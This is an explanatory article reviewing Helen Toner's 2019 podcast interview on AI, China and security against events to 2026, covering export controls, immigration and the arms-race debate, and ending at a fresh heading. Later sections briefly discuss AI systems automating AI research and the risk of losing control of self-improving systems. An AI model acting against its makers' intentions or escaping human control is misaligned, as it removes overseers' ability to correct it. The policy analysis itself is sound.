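# Helen Toner's 2019 interview on AI, China and national security, and how it reads in 2026

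## What did Toner say about AI in 2019, and how did her forecasts turn out?

Helen Toner is an Australian researcher on artificial intelligence and national security. She runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University in Washington that she helped found in 2019. Many people know her as one of the four OpenAI board members who voted to remove the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. On 17 July 2019, the 80,000 Hours Podcast published a long interview with her about AI, China and careers in government, titled *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). Robert Wiblin interviewed her as research director of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers.

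Toner made several claims in 2019 that can now be checked against events. She described what kind of technology AI is and guessed where armed forces would use it first. She also argued that the US could not keep AI within its borders, and that talk of an arms race with China was premature. In September 2025 she reviewed the interview and spoke with Wiblin again, and 80,000 Hours published that conversation in November.

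### A six-month-old think tank

Toner studied chemical engineering and languages at the University of Melbourne, according to her CSET biography. She later worked as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where she advised officials and grant-makers on AI policy. She left to spend nine months in Beijing, studying Chinese for 20 hours a week and following the local AI scene as an affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. She heard about the plan for CSET while she was there.

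Toner told Wiblin she felt "in no way qualified to call myself an expert on China". She rated herself an "advanced beginner" in machine learning, the method behind current AI, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. She said both kinds of knowledge still helped her in Washington because most other people in the room had less. In June 2019, a few weeks before the interview came out, she testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to look for risks in American dealings with China.

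CSET existed because officials had begun to face decisions about AI without time to prepare for them. Toner described overworked people who covered a dozen subjects and could not easily tell good analysis from a cliché. She expected her colleagues to help by spending months on a question and producing something specific, rather than by having brilliant new ideas. On immigration, for instance, one fellow was studying particular visas, their conditions, and the route from student status to permanent residence, so that a policymaker could take three changes directly from a paper. CSET had also urged the federal standards agency, NIST, to build a national test bed for AI products and to write technical standards for their safety and reliability.

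The other aim was to train a generation of people who understood machine learning in some detail and could also talk to an undersecretary of defense in terms that official would use. Alongside the analysts, Toner had a team of data scientists, on the theory that intelligence agencies were neglecting useful information, such as research papers, investment records and job postings, because it was public. In 2025 she gave the example of a study in which CSET's researchers used almost 3,000 AI tenders from the Chinese military to find out which firms and universities were supplying it. By then the staff had grown from 30 to about 50. In 2019 she had allowed that AI might "do a bit of a blockchain" and lose its relevance within a couple of years, in which case CSET would pick another technology.

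### The funder and its critics

Open Philanthropy, Toner's former employer, launched CSET with $55 million over five years, its largest grant at the time. Wiblin told listeners at the start of the episode that CSET's biggest donor also supported his own organization, 80,000 Hours. He still challenged Toner, asking whether government might do better to stay out of AI altogether and whether the arms race was a fantasy.

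In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy explained why it funded the center (CSET). It argued that security officials focused too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can worsen arms-race dynamics, and that well-informed advisers might correct this. It worried that useful advice might be impossible so early and that attention to AI and security might lead to harmful regulation. Its case also relied heavily on CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency, and it said it would have to reconsider if he left. Matheny left for the Biden White House in 2021, but the funder continued its support. After Open Philanthropy added another $42 million, CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million.

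By October 2023 this money had attracted hostile attention. Critics in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* objected to grants and salaries that reached congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, including CSET. Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University feared that talk of distant catastrophe would draw attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Raji added that licensing rules for advanced AI would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to the funder. Fortune (2023) presented the story as one of covert influence. Tessa Baker, speaking for CSET, replied that the center kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers did emphasise present-day harms.

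The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) brought a second round of criticism. Matheny had brought Ben Buchanan, a CSET colleague, into the White House under a law that lets agencies borrow academics. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), had invested early in Anthropic, which later defended the chip restrictions Buchanan worked on. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and reported only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper conceded that such ties do not prove donors dictated anything.

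"Covert" is a poor description of CSET, because Muehlhauser (2019) announced the funder's support in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* on the same day as Georgetown did. A better objection is that one donor's interests decided which subject would get a well-staffed institute. Baker's claim of control over findings does not answer that objection. The 2019 interview does count against the charge that CSET preached apocalypse, at least for its early years, because Toner placed the most speculative kind of AI outside CSET's work altogether.

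### Electricity, bombs, statistics and oil

Her main message to the commission had been that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that changes many sectors at once. She compared it to electricity. When armies electrified, electric weapons mattered less than the changes to communications, transport and supply chains. She thought officials tended to picture AI as a single object that a country can possess and guard, like a rocket or an aircraft.

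Nuclear weapons are at the opposite extreme, because one can sensibly ask whether a country has them, how many, and of which types. Toner saw no equivalent for AI, and she found even "autonomous weapon" hard to define, since it is unclear whether the term covers land mines or missile defence systems that fire automatically. If AI mostly means software that gradually gets better and needs fewer people to run it, a strategist who reasons from nuclear deterrence will be looking for the wrong thing, because there is no day on which a rival acquires AI and no stockpile to count.

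So asking who will get AI first is about as strange as asking who got electricity first. Toner would rather ask who manages to put AI into widespread use, and for what, and her doubts about an arms race start from this point.

To catch the mistake, she also suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" and checking whether the sentence still makes sense, a trick she thought she had picked up from Ryan Calo at the University of Washington. For example, it makes little sense to demand that America keep advanced statistics to itself. Wiblin countered that during the Second World War, statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on destroyed tanks, and their governments had good reason to keep the method secret. Toner replied that this was a specific application. A state might protect one trained model, or one dataset behind a critical system, but protecting statistics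 in general "would be a much heavier lift".

Toner most disliked the slogan that data is "the new oil". People concluded from it that China, with its huge population and weak privacy rules, must be the Saudi Arabia of data, a phrase she attributed to the investor Kai-Fu Lee. Wiblin objected that data, unlike oil, can be copied and used by more than one person. Toner thought it also mattered that oil can power all kinds of machines, while data suited to one task is often useless for another. Shopping records help a company recommend products but don't help a system interpret satellite images, an area where she believed the US had a massive lead. She acknowledged that engineers were getting better at transfer learning, which means training a system on one dataset and then adapting it to a different problem, and that a mass of consumer chat logs might help with language.

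Toner's hedge has held up better than her claim. Developers now train general models on enormous quantities of internet text, and people use those models for many purposes that nobody collected the text for. In the 2025 conversation with 80,000 Hours, Toner listed this kind of training among the big advances of the past decade and mentioned the military's worries about models built on the open internet. Text, at least, turned out to be more like oil than she had allowed. Still, the conclusion about China does not follow, because this text is not a collection of consumer records held by one government. Compute, the computing power for training and running models, became the dominant input, and in 2025 she called its growth the clearest trend in AI of the past 10 or 15 years.

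Both speakers named differences between AI and electricity. Toner thought the largest was the machine learning research community, whose members publish openly, push the technology forward and may react badly to government policy. She knew of nothing similar in the history of electrification. Wiblin pointed out that two people cannot use the same electricity, while millions can run copies of one algorithm, so AI might spread faster and with less physical infrastructure. That is true of a finished model, but building and running the most capable ones takes land, energy and, in one Gulf deal that Toner discussed in 2025, hundreds of thousands of chips. AI's need for physical infrastructure has made it more like electricity than Wiblin expected.

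Wiblin also asked what an "electricity and security" institute founded in the late nineteenth century could usefully have done. Toner had been looking up books on electrification just before the call, but said she had not considered the question as much as she would have liked. She guessed that such a group could have worked out some consequences in advance, such as how command would change once officers could reach distant units quickly. Her answer leaves open whether an institute like hers can change the long-run course of such a technology.

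### The battlefield and the back office

By 2019, one of Toner's earlier forecasts had already proved partly right. At an Oxford workshop in February 2017, she and others predicted that people would use machine learning to fake video, probably for political ends. The first deepfakes appeared before their report came out a year later, but they were pornographic rather than political.

Toner based her military forecasts on the weaknesses of 2019's machine learning, which was brittle and easy to fool, and did "unpredictable things for confusing reasons". That made it poorly suited to a battlefield, where conditions change constantly and an enemy is trying to mislead you. She therefore thought it premature to put AI weapons at the centre of the discussion, though she expected armed forces to deploy them eventually. She expected AI to arrive sooner where mistakes would matter less. She called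 the Department of Defense "basically one huge back office", and expected it to adopt commercial software for logistics, personnel and finance well before two drone swarms fought over the South China Sea with no humans involved.

Later evidence supports Toner on the pace of military adoption, though much of it is her own testimony. In 2025 she told 80,000 Hours that the armed forces were keen to use AI but that adoption would be "slow and piecemeal and a slog". The military had not designed its research for software, or its testing for systems whose behaviour varies from one run to the next. A CSET case study followed one AI system that did reach operational use, which Toner called the exception. The system's success depended on leaders who understood the technology, the operations and the contracting rules.

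The record is less clear on which military uses of AI came first. By 2025 CSET was studying decision support systems, software that helps commanders understand a situation and choose what to do. These systems are neither payroll software nor weapons, and their mistakes can have serious consequences. According to CSET's list of Toner's press appearances, in 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with seven large technology companies to bring AI into classified systems, and entered an escalating dispute with Anthropic over military uses. None of this shows that personnel and finance software came first, but it does fit her broader view that AI would spread through everything an army does, not only its weapons.

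Brittleness is harder to judge, because slow purchasing is little evidence of how a model would behave in combat. In 2025 Toner was still asking why AI systems "fail in these weird ways", and she said the only way to find out whether one would work in a given setting was basically to try it. She also gave a reason why commanders might not wait to find out. Officers talk about the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) and want to complete it faster than the opponent. If speed is worth that much, an army may hand decisions to a system it does not fully trust. In 2019 she had expected unreliability to delay adoption, but this incentive favors faster adoption.

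### Hacking as "fertile ground"

Wiblin recalled Toner's earlier prediction that AI would first become a security problem in computer networks, and she stood by it. She argued that software improves faster than hardware, and that a state can gradually make its hacking tools more autonomous without buying new hardware such as tanks. Hacking also suits machine learning, which works best with quick feedback. A system could practise on a simulated copy of an adversary's network, learning to find weaknesses and cover its tracks, whereas a robot has to learn slowly in the physical world. She called this "very fertile ground", but cautioned that she was not a cybersecurity expert. She did not think such methods were widely used yet. As far as she knew, even the entrants in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, an automated hacking contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, had not used machine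 learning.

Four months later, CSET had funding to study the question. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant record lists $2 million over two years for research on AI in attack and defence and on the risk of accidents in cyber operations.

Of her forecasts about the technology, this one has held up best. In 2025 Toner named hacking and bioweapons as the two misuses of AI that people raised most often. She also imagined a disaffected young person using a version of ChatGPT two generations on to carry out a fairly sophisticated attack. The following year CSET listed a Fortune op-ed, to which she had contributed, about an AI-driven cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts a vast collection of publicly available models. As with deepfakes, the details differ from what she described in 2019. She was thinking then of states, and of a specialised program training inside a simulated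 network, whereas the danger she described in 2025 was a general-purpose assistant that anyone could use.

### General AI "on the weekends"

In 2019, Wiblin asked Toner whether she or anyone in Washington thought about general-purpose AI. He described machine learning systems that could learn language and general reasoning and handle unfamiliar areas as people do, instead of each program doing one task. This was close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Toner answered that she did not consider it in her day job, though it was "interesting to read about on the weekends". She saw "a healthy skepticism" in Washington, and CSET was there to help with decisions coming up soon.

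These were reasonable priorities for a new think tank. No official in 2019 had to make a decision about AGI, and an institute that opened with the subject might have lost its audience. But as a forecast of where the technology was going, they left out the most important development. Toner did mention an early sign of it in the interview, an OpenAI program called GPT-2 that wrote convincing passages of text, but only because OpenAI had angered other researchers by holding back the full version. ChatGPT followed in late 2022, and Toner later said that AI was "the main character on Capitol Hill" for the next two years.

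The omission matters for her analogies because electricity does not design better generators and statistics does not do the statistician's job. If an AI system can do AI research, having it early might bring an advantage that having electricity early never did. Replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" hides that possibility, along with the possibility that a general model could help a novice do expert work or pursue aims its makers did not intend.

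By 2025, what had been weekend reading was part of CSET's work. CSET was preparing to recruit a researcher for frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, and had held a workshop on automating AI research. The press covered the resulting report in January 2026. According to CSET's summary, leading companies had already started using their own AI systems to speed up research and development, with each generation helping to build the next.

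Toner has not switched from the electricity view to its opposite. When Wiblin asked her in 2025 whether AI was a tool or a new form of life, she said she didn't know yet. She praised Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay on AI as a "normal technology" resembles her 2019 argument, but she doubted that people would hand over power as cautiously as the two men hoped. She also told 80,000 Hours about a frustrating result from the workshop. Participants disagreed sharply about where automated research would lead, yet they struggled to name any early evidence that would show who was right. People who expected bottlenecks could take rapid progress to mean that the limits would arrive sooner, while those who expected an explosion could blame each setback on a clumsy interface or a shortage of chips and predict a bigger jump once someone fixed it.

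## Was she right that the US could not lock AI inside its borders?

If AI is more like electricity than the bomb, a government that tries to guard it as a national secret will probably use the wrong tools. The tools Toner had in mind in 2019 were export controls, which forbid or license the transfer of a technology to foreigners, and limits on immigration. The two overlap, because when a foreign national works on a controlled technology in an American laboratory, US law treats that as a "deemed export". Toner explained that the technology has gone "into their foreign brain".

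### Rockets and research papers

In the Wiblin and Harris interview, Toner said such rules make sense if a government can contain the technology and researchers accept that it should. Rocketry meets both conditions. Rockets are basically missiles, and most engineers already agree that North Korea should not have the designs.

Machine learning met neither condition. Researchers posted almost all their results online, and many built their systems with TensorFlow and PyTorch, free software from Google and Facebook. They also cared a great deal about publishing openly. OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 had already angered many of them, and Toner expected a government order to anger them more. Some Americans would leave for Canada or Britain and some Chinese and Russian researchers would go home, so the US would lose people it needed and the ideas would still get out.

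Wiblin asked whether anyone had kept an advance in software secret for long. Toner's best example was offensive hacking, where some states seem to have abilities that others lack. She thought secrecy was easier there because the work has no civilian use. People who believed their research could transform healthcare or education, she suggested, might be less willing to spend their careers working in secret at the National Security Agency.

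Her case had met some resistance at the commission's hearing in June 2019. The former senator James Talent asked whether any of the witnesses thought America need not worry about Beijing taking its technology (official record, USCC 2019). Toner said she was concerned, but that while a researcher can take a rocket-fuel formula home and use it immediately, nobody can take home the advantage that Google and Facebook get from having the whole world use their platforms. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military who testified beside her, pointed out that Beijing was launching platforms of its own. A simpler problem with Toner's answer is that a Chinese laboratory can train whatever it likes with PyTorch without owning it, so although openness may well benefit the US, it can benefit China too.

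Toner accepted some restrictions, but her written advice was to keep them narrow, explain the reasons clearly and ask technical experts about side effects. She doubted that controls on AI would do much to curb even the surveillance of Uighurs in Xinjiang. The police there used widely available tools such as facial recognition, along with checkpoints and phone seizures, so she wanted Congress to condemn the abuses directly.

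An early American control on AI software was narrow in the way she recommended, covering only one application. In January 2020, the Trump administration began requiring companies to get a special licence before selling certain satellite-imagery software abroad (Bown, 2020).

Some of the openness she described has since gone. The leading American companies now keep the weights (the numbers that training produces) of their best models secret. A closed model seems much easier for a country to guard. But when 80,000 Hours asked her in 2025 whether the US was on track to stop China stealing one, she answered "No". Her best hope was that Beijing would see so little difference between open and closed models that it would not bother.

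### The missing chips

Toner and Wiblin did not discuss AI chips in their 2019 interview. Toner's written testimony ended with seven recommendations, including easier immigration and more money for basic research, but none concerned chips or the machines that make them. Yet in 2025 Wiblin named CSET as one of the groups whose analysis had led to American controls on both. Someone who knew only the first interview might conclude that she had changed her position.

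CSET was already working on export controls when Toner gave the interview. Six months earlier, in January, CSET (2019) wrote to the Commerce Department about possible controls on AI and warned of substantial security risks if democracies lost their lead. According to Toner, the center spent that year studying what goes into AI progress (talent, data and compute) and identified chipmaking equipment as the thing to control. Flynn (2020) then set out the options for officials in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*. Two months later, Carrick Flynn and Saif Khan published a paper, cited in CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints*, whose title describes the strategy: *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*.

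In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) proposed that the US and its allies refuse to sell China advanced chipmaking machines, so that it would have to go on importing its best chips. China was giving its chip industry about $15 billion a year in subsidies, but of an initial $12.7 billion, 65% went to chip factories, 17% to chip designers, and only 8% to equipment and materials. The new factories would therefore still need foreign machines. Khan wanted the US and its allies to keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial use, while blocking sales for purposes such as nuclear weapons design and mass surveillance. He also wanted to loosen the deemed-export rules so that foreigners could work in the American chip industry.

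This is consistent with what Toner said in 2019, since it leaves research and researchers alone. She was right about the ideas and the people, but the interview was a poor guide to what a government could do, because a listener could easily have concluded that there was nothing else to control. Training an advanced model takes a lot of hardware, only a few companies can make the best hardware, and customs officers can stop it at a port.

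### Four things at the border

In 2025 Toner added a question to her earlier conditions about what the buyer will do instead if a country refuses to sell something. Refusing to export light bulbs, for example, achieves nothing because the customer buys them elsewhere.

Trying to keep a published algorithm from China would do little, because anyone can already download it without going through a seller, and AI researchers would resent the attempt. A government can turn a researcher away at the border, but other researchers will object, and the person can do the same work in Toronto, London or Beijing. The restriction then gives a competitor the expertise it was supposed to protect.

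Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines use very short wavelengths of light to print the finest patterns on chips. A single Dutch company makes them, and delivering one takes several jumbo jets. A Chinese factory that cannot buy the machine has no other supplier, and building a substitute could take many years. AI researchers have little reason to object to controls on these machines, but the controls depend on the consent of allied governments. Khan therefore wanted joint controls and warned against acting alone where other suppliers exist. Toner said there was a "really solid" case for controlling equipment of this kind, and she put specialised chip-design software in the same category.

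The case of data-centre chips is harder to judge. Few companies can make the best ones, but chips are much easier to smuggle than lithography machines. A buyer who is refused can also use a weaker chip, rent computing time abroad or order from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Toner thought renting was a decent compromise for a government that wants both the income and the power to cut a customer off. Renting makes less sense for a government that wants China to have as little computing power as possible.

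### A policy with four purposes

In October 2022, two months after Congress approved subsidies for chip factories at home, the Biden administration restricted exports to China of both advanced chips and the technology for making them, according to the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*. Nvidia, the main American designer of AI chips, responded by selling China slightly slower chips, which the Commerce Department found were nearly as good for training AI models. CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that the government extended the rules to many more chips and chipmaking machines in October 2023 and made further major changes in December 2024 and January 2025.

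The second Trump administration has been less consistent. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it reversed that decision. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. In June 2026 official policy still kept Nvidia's most advanced generation, Blackwell, out of China. The White House called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in July 2025 but had not imposed them almost a year later.

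Toner complained that officials kept changing their reasons for the chip controls. They first cited China's armed forces and human rights abuses, but drones use small chips rather than data-centre ones, and facial recognition does not need a giant cluster. Officials then said they wanted to stop China building very advanced AI. She thought this reason made the most sense, because such systems do need huge numbers of the best chips. By 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was defining victory as market share for American chips.

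Every advanced chip sold to China serves Sacks's goal of market share but undermines the goal of holding back Chinese AI. Sales figures cannot show whether the policy is working until someone chooses between the two goals. In 2019 Toner asked the government to explain its restrictions clearly so that researchers would accept them, but officials also need that explanation to judge whether the policy is working.

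She also thought the argument over chips had drawn attention away from chipmaking equipment, where the case for export controls was stronger. Her colleagues were asking why the government had granted so many licences to export that equipment.

### Did the controls help China's chipmakers?

The main objection to the controls is that they push China to build what it can no longer buy. CSET knew about this risk early. Its summary of Flynn's brief mentions import substitution, in which a country learns to replace foreign goods with its own, and the erosion of the allies' advantage. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that this has now happened with chipmaking equipment. It describes Chinese factories replacing American tools in their production lines with tools from domestic and third-country suppliers. American toolmakers then lose revenue that would have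 paid for research, so a control meant to preserve their lead could shrink it.

Toner replied that by 2015 at the latest, China's leaders assumed the US would cut them off, and that the first Trump administration's actions against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei confirmed this. Beijing was already spending enormous sums on its chip industry, which was still struggling. She therefore doubted that the equipment controls had changed Beijing's plans much. She was less sure about the chip controls, and said she had not seen good evidence on how much they had helped Chinese firms.

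Electric cars are a useful comparison. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that Tesla faced no such barrier when it moved into China in 2018, and that local suppliers grew up around its Shanghai factory until more than 95% of its parts were Chinese. Selling freely to China did not keep it dependent. The same analysis says China has progressed more slowly in chipmaking tools mainly because they are much harder to make. That weakens the claim that controls created China's toolmakers, but it also means the controls are not the only reason those toolmakers lag.

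The evidence on output is thin but mostly favours Toner. When Khan wrote in January 2021, China could make small quantities of chips three generations behind the best. Huawei later announced some impressive AI chips, but according to Toner it had used a front company to trick TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, into producing key parts of them. She urged people to ask how many chips China could make by itself, rather than how good the announced ones were. In September 2025 she said China was struggling to meet even its own demand. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, likewise concludes that the equipment rules have significantly set back China's production of AI chips.

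In 2025, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the Nvidia chips that Washington was arguing about. That could be a sign of confidence in Huawei, but Toner thought it might equally be a bargaining position. She noted that the US had so far responded by becoming keener to sell.

None of this has kept China out of advanced AI. CSIS judged in 2025 that China's AI sector remained competitive despite years of controls. The US has had some success in restricting one ingredient of AI, but it has not kept the technology inside its borders.

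### A contest that was America's to lose

Toner's alternative in 2019 was to attract talented people. She argued that the contest for AI talent was America's to lose, and that observers in Washington underestimated how much foreigners wanted to come. Two of her friends studying machine learning at Tsinghua, one of China's best universities, took for granted that the most desirable internships were at American companies.

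She also cited a chart from a 2016 economics paper on global talent flows, which showed the US with a net gain of around 190,000 inventors and China with a net loss of around 50,000. She told Wiblin she was "eyeballing" these numbers, and they are a rough guide at best. The chart counted patent holders in every field, not just AI, and it missed the many AI researchers who publish papers but never file a patent. It also predated China's big push into AI. Toner admitted she had not seen a similar chart for AI researchers, but guessed it would look much the same.

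Better data show a smaller and shrinking American lead. MacroPolo, a think tank, tracked researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Among the top fifth of researchers, the share working in the US fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%. By 2022 almost half of this group had taken their first degree in China. Toner expected China to get gradually better at keeping its own graduates, but it improved quickly. These figures do not contradict her other prediction, that China would not become a magnet for people from elsewhere.

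She called easier immigration for AI scientists a "no-brainer", politics aside. But any small immigration bill tended to turn into a fight over the whole system, so CSET looked for changes that agencies could make without Congress. At the hearing she had described the existing rules as a "self-inflicted wound" and suggested lifting the cap for AI workers on H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreigners.

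The government has since made skilled immigration harder. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B applications. Toner told 80,000 Hours that month that deterring skilled immigrants and cutting science funding were among the most damaging things the administration had done to American competitiveness. She said that immigrants had founded roughly half of the top startups and that the US could not match China or India from its own population alone. She saw no strategy behind the policy, only factions within the administration pursuing different goals. She also expected the United Arab Emirates to recruit the engineers whom America turned away.

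In 2019 Toner feared that a misguided attempt to protect AI would drive researchers out. The threat has come instead from a broader hostility to immigration, which has little to do with AI. Her warning about what the US would lose if researchers left still applies.

### Buying time

A government that cannot contain AI for good may still be able to slow its spread, and much of what Toner now proposes is about using the time gained. One proposal concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. She likes them and signed a call for better American ones, on the grounds that they spread access and influence and make the technology easier to scrutinise. But she would not want companies to race to release their most advanced models this way, and favours a delay of perhaps six, 12 or 18 months, during which the developer offers the model only through its own servers. If testers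 or users find something dangerous in that period, the company can still withdraw the model or add safeguards, which it cannot do once thousands of people have their own copies.

This develops a view she held in 2019, when she welcomed a debate about whether AI research should always be completely open. She thought it very unlikely that government should lead that debate.

Her other proposal concerns capabilities that will spread whatever anyone does. She argues that people who worry about the misuse of AI have borrowed too much from nuclear non-proliferation. The first model to reach a new level of ability takes enormous computing power, but the amount needed to match it then falls quickly. The image-recognition system AlexNet was a difficult achievement in 2012 and GPT-3 was a leading language model in 2020, but both are now trivial to reproduce. To permanently stop a dangerous ability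 from spreading, a government would have to restrict ever smaller quantities of chips and monitor how more and more people used them. Toner thinks this would be authoritarian and would still not stop a determined attacker.

She would rather use what she calls an "adaptation buffer", the time between when people can see that a specific dangerous ability will become widely available and when it does. In 2025 she believed the world was already in such a period for AI that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Governments could use this time to strengthen biodefence, screen orders for synthetic DNA and monitor terrorist groups, while AI companies trained their models to refuse dangerous requests.

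Wiblin objected that there may be no affordable defence against an engineered pandemic, in which case preventing the spread of the models might be the only option, however unpleasant. Toner answered that she rejected non-proliferation because it would fail and leave a world that had relied on it unprepared, not because it was unpleasant. She also thought people exaggerated how inevitable catastrophic attacks were, because many frightening and apparently easy ones had never happened.

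Her answer is strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a temporary one. Restricting chips or delaying a release could be worthwhile if it gives a country a few more years to build better defences, even though neither can work forever. Her own proposal for open models depends on that reasoning. She conceded that the time available may sometimes be too short to prepare, and that the proposal addresses people who misuse AI, not AI systems that act against their makers' intentions.

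## Is the US in an AI race with China, and has her answer changed?

If the US and China are racing toward a finish line, the US could lose everything by holding back a model for 12 months, whereas in an ordinary competition it would lose some sales and influence. Toner has never accepted that the two countries are in a race, but she gave different reasons in 2025 than in 2019.

### One part of a larger rivalry

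Wiblin admitted in the Wiblin and Harris interview that he often spoke of an AI arms race because comparing it to the Cold War was a quick way to explain why AI mattered to security. Toner rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, and she also thought AI took up more of the discussion than it deserved because it was glamorous. She preferred to treat AI as one part of China's growing wealth and power, which affected the US whatever happened in machine learning.

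Toner said the Chinese government was taking "more concerted and more serious action" on machine learning than the US government was. But its public messages were almost entirely about economic gain, and she had heard very little talk of arms races during her time in Beijing. She cautioned that such messages are weak evidence of motives.

Wiblin suggested that slow bureaucracies might ease tensions, since neither side would expect the other to deploy new systems suddenly. Toner agreed only in part. She said a military's job is to worry about what an adversary is building in secret, and that the US had underestimated China's speed before. On that reasoning, an arms race could begin even if neither side had a weapon that justified one.

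She thought Americans misread the Chinese Communist Party by treating it as a new Soviet Union. Moscow had wanted to spread its ideology across the world, while the Party's main goal was stability and control at home. Toner found it more logical that controlling the population would absorb money and attention Beijing might otherwise spend on foreign affairs than that China would perfect its surveillance on its own citizens and then use it abroad, as some people had concluded. When Wiblin took this to mean the two countries had little reason to clash, she disagreed and mentioned Taiwan and the South China Sea.

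She advised thinking about "US interests as opposed to US supremacy". The US had been without a rival superpower for only about 30 years of its history, and she wanted officials to ask what arrangement with a stronger China they could live with if they could not stop its rise. She called this "a little bit heretical" in Washington. She thought a more hostile relationship was probably inevitable, but she criticised how Trump had brought it about, because "America first" gave allies no reason to join in and offering to bargain over Huawei in a trade deal made American security warnings harder to believe.

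### Where is the finish line?

By 2025 Toner was "perfectly happy" to say that the US was competing with China on AI. She told 80,000 Hours that a race also needs a finish line, after which coming second is worthless. She had heard people assume that the finish line was AI that can improve itself or build its own successor.

The argument for a winner-take-all race is that a lead of a few months would keep growing until the leader could disable its rival's networks or weapons. Suppose an American company builds a system that does AI research as well as its best staff do, and no Chinese company can match it for six months. The American company runs thousands of copies, which produce a better system sooner than people could have, and that system produces the next. By the time a Chinese company reaches the original level, the American one is further ahead than when it started. Anyone who believes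 this will see each pause for safety as helping China.

CSET reported that leading companies have already begun using AI to speed up their research, but faster research alone does not create a finish line. If American and Chinese companies both speed up, they may stay the same distance apart. For the argument to hold, the leader must keep gaining more than the follower, even though the follower can copy what works with less computing power. A widening gap between the two countries' models would be evidence for the race. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 do not show the gap widening, but they are crude, and a six-month lag means a larger difference in ability when the technology is advancing faster.

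Toner thought AI might instead improve gradually and spread to more uses, so that the competition would continue without anyone winning it. She also pointed out that if China can steal the best American model, there is less to gain from training it first. Wiblin replied that computing power would still matter, because a country with few chips can do less with a stolen model, and Toner agreed. In *AI 2027*, a published scenario of how AI might develop, China steals a model but progresses more slowly because it has less computing power. Toner therefore saw theft as a reason to ask what the US would gain by taking the risks of moving fast, rather than as a decisive argument.

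People who believe in the race can answer that a finish line only has to be possible for the race to matter, because losing would be so bad. That risk is a good reason to protect a lead in computing power and improve security, but a poor reason to build self-improving systems before anyone knows how to control them, since a country that loses control of such a system has not won the race.

Her answer has changed from no to possibly. In 2019 she argued that AI was too broad a technology to race for. In 2025 she described a kind of AI that could make the race real, but said it was not at all clear that this would happen.

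### How far behind is China?

In 2023 Toner and her co-authors wrote in Foreign Affairs that China was two to three years behind. They got the figure from investors and others in China, and used it to argue that fear of China was no reason to leave American AI unregulated. Two years later she called the estimate "clearly not right anymore" but stood by the argument.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had done most to discredit the figure. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. By Toner's count, this was only three months after OpenAI released the first such model, o1, and it was the narrowest gap she had seen. Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that within days Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, was repeating the phrase "Sputnik moment" to his colleagues. Others dug up the Foreign Affairs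 article to mock it.

R1 surprised and impressed Toner, but she thought claims that the gap had vanished were exaggerated. She cited Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, who had observed that reasoning models were new and did not yet need much computing power, so this was the easiest time to copy them. OpenAI then scaled the method up and previewed a stronger model, o3, in December 2024. Nine months later, Toner knew of no Chinese company that had shown anything as good. She estimated the lag at six to 12 months and said she might have to raise that estimate.

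A year later, the best-known estimate was at the bottom of her range. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that the US led by about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI had claimed near-parity that July, when it released its Kimi K3 model. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire judged K3 to be probably China's most capable model and the best open-weight model anywhere. He did not take Moonshot's claim at face value, and pointed to a joint assessment by the American and British governments. A developer can choose comparisons that make its model look good, so Sullivan's figure is safer to rely on, although it is one former official's judgement.

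Any such figure depends on which models one compares. OpenAI sold o3 as a finished product that was good at using tools such as web search, while DeepSeek and Alibaba typically publish a model for others to build on. The figure also changes if one counts from a preview rather than a release, and it leaves out any models that companies are using privately.

A lag in months, such as Sullivan's six, also measures only the most advanced models, not the spread of AI, which mattered more to Toner in 2019. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, distinguishes three races: to build the best models, to spread AI through each country's own economy, and to spread it abroad. He doubts that China is as far ahead in adoption as many people assume.

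### What does Beijing want?

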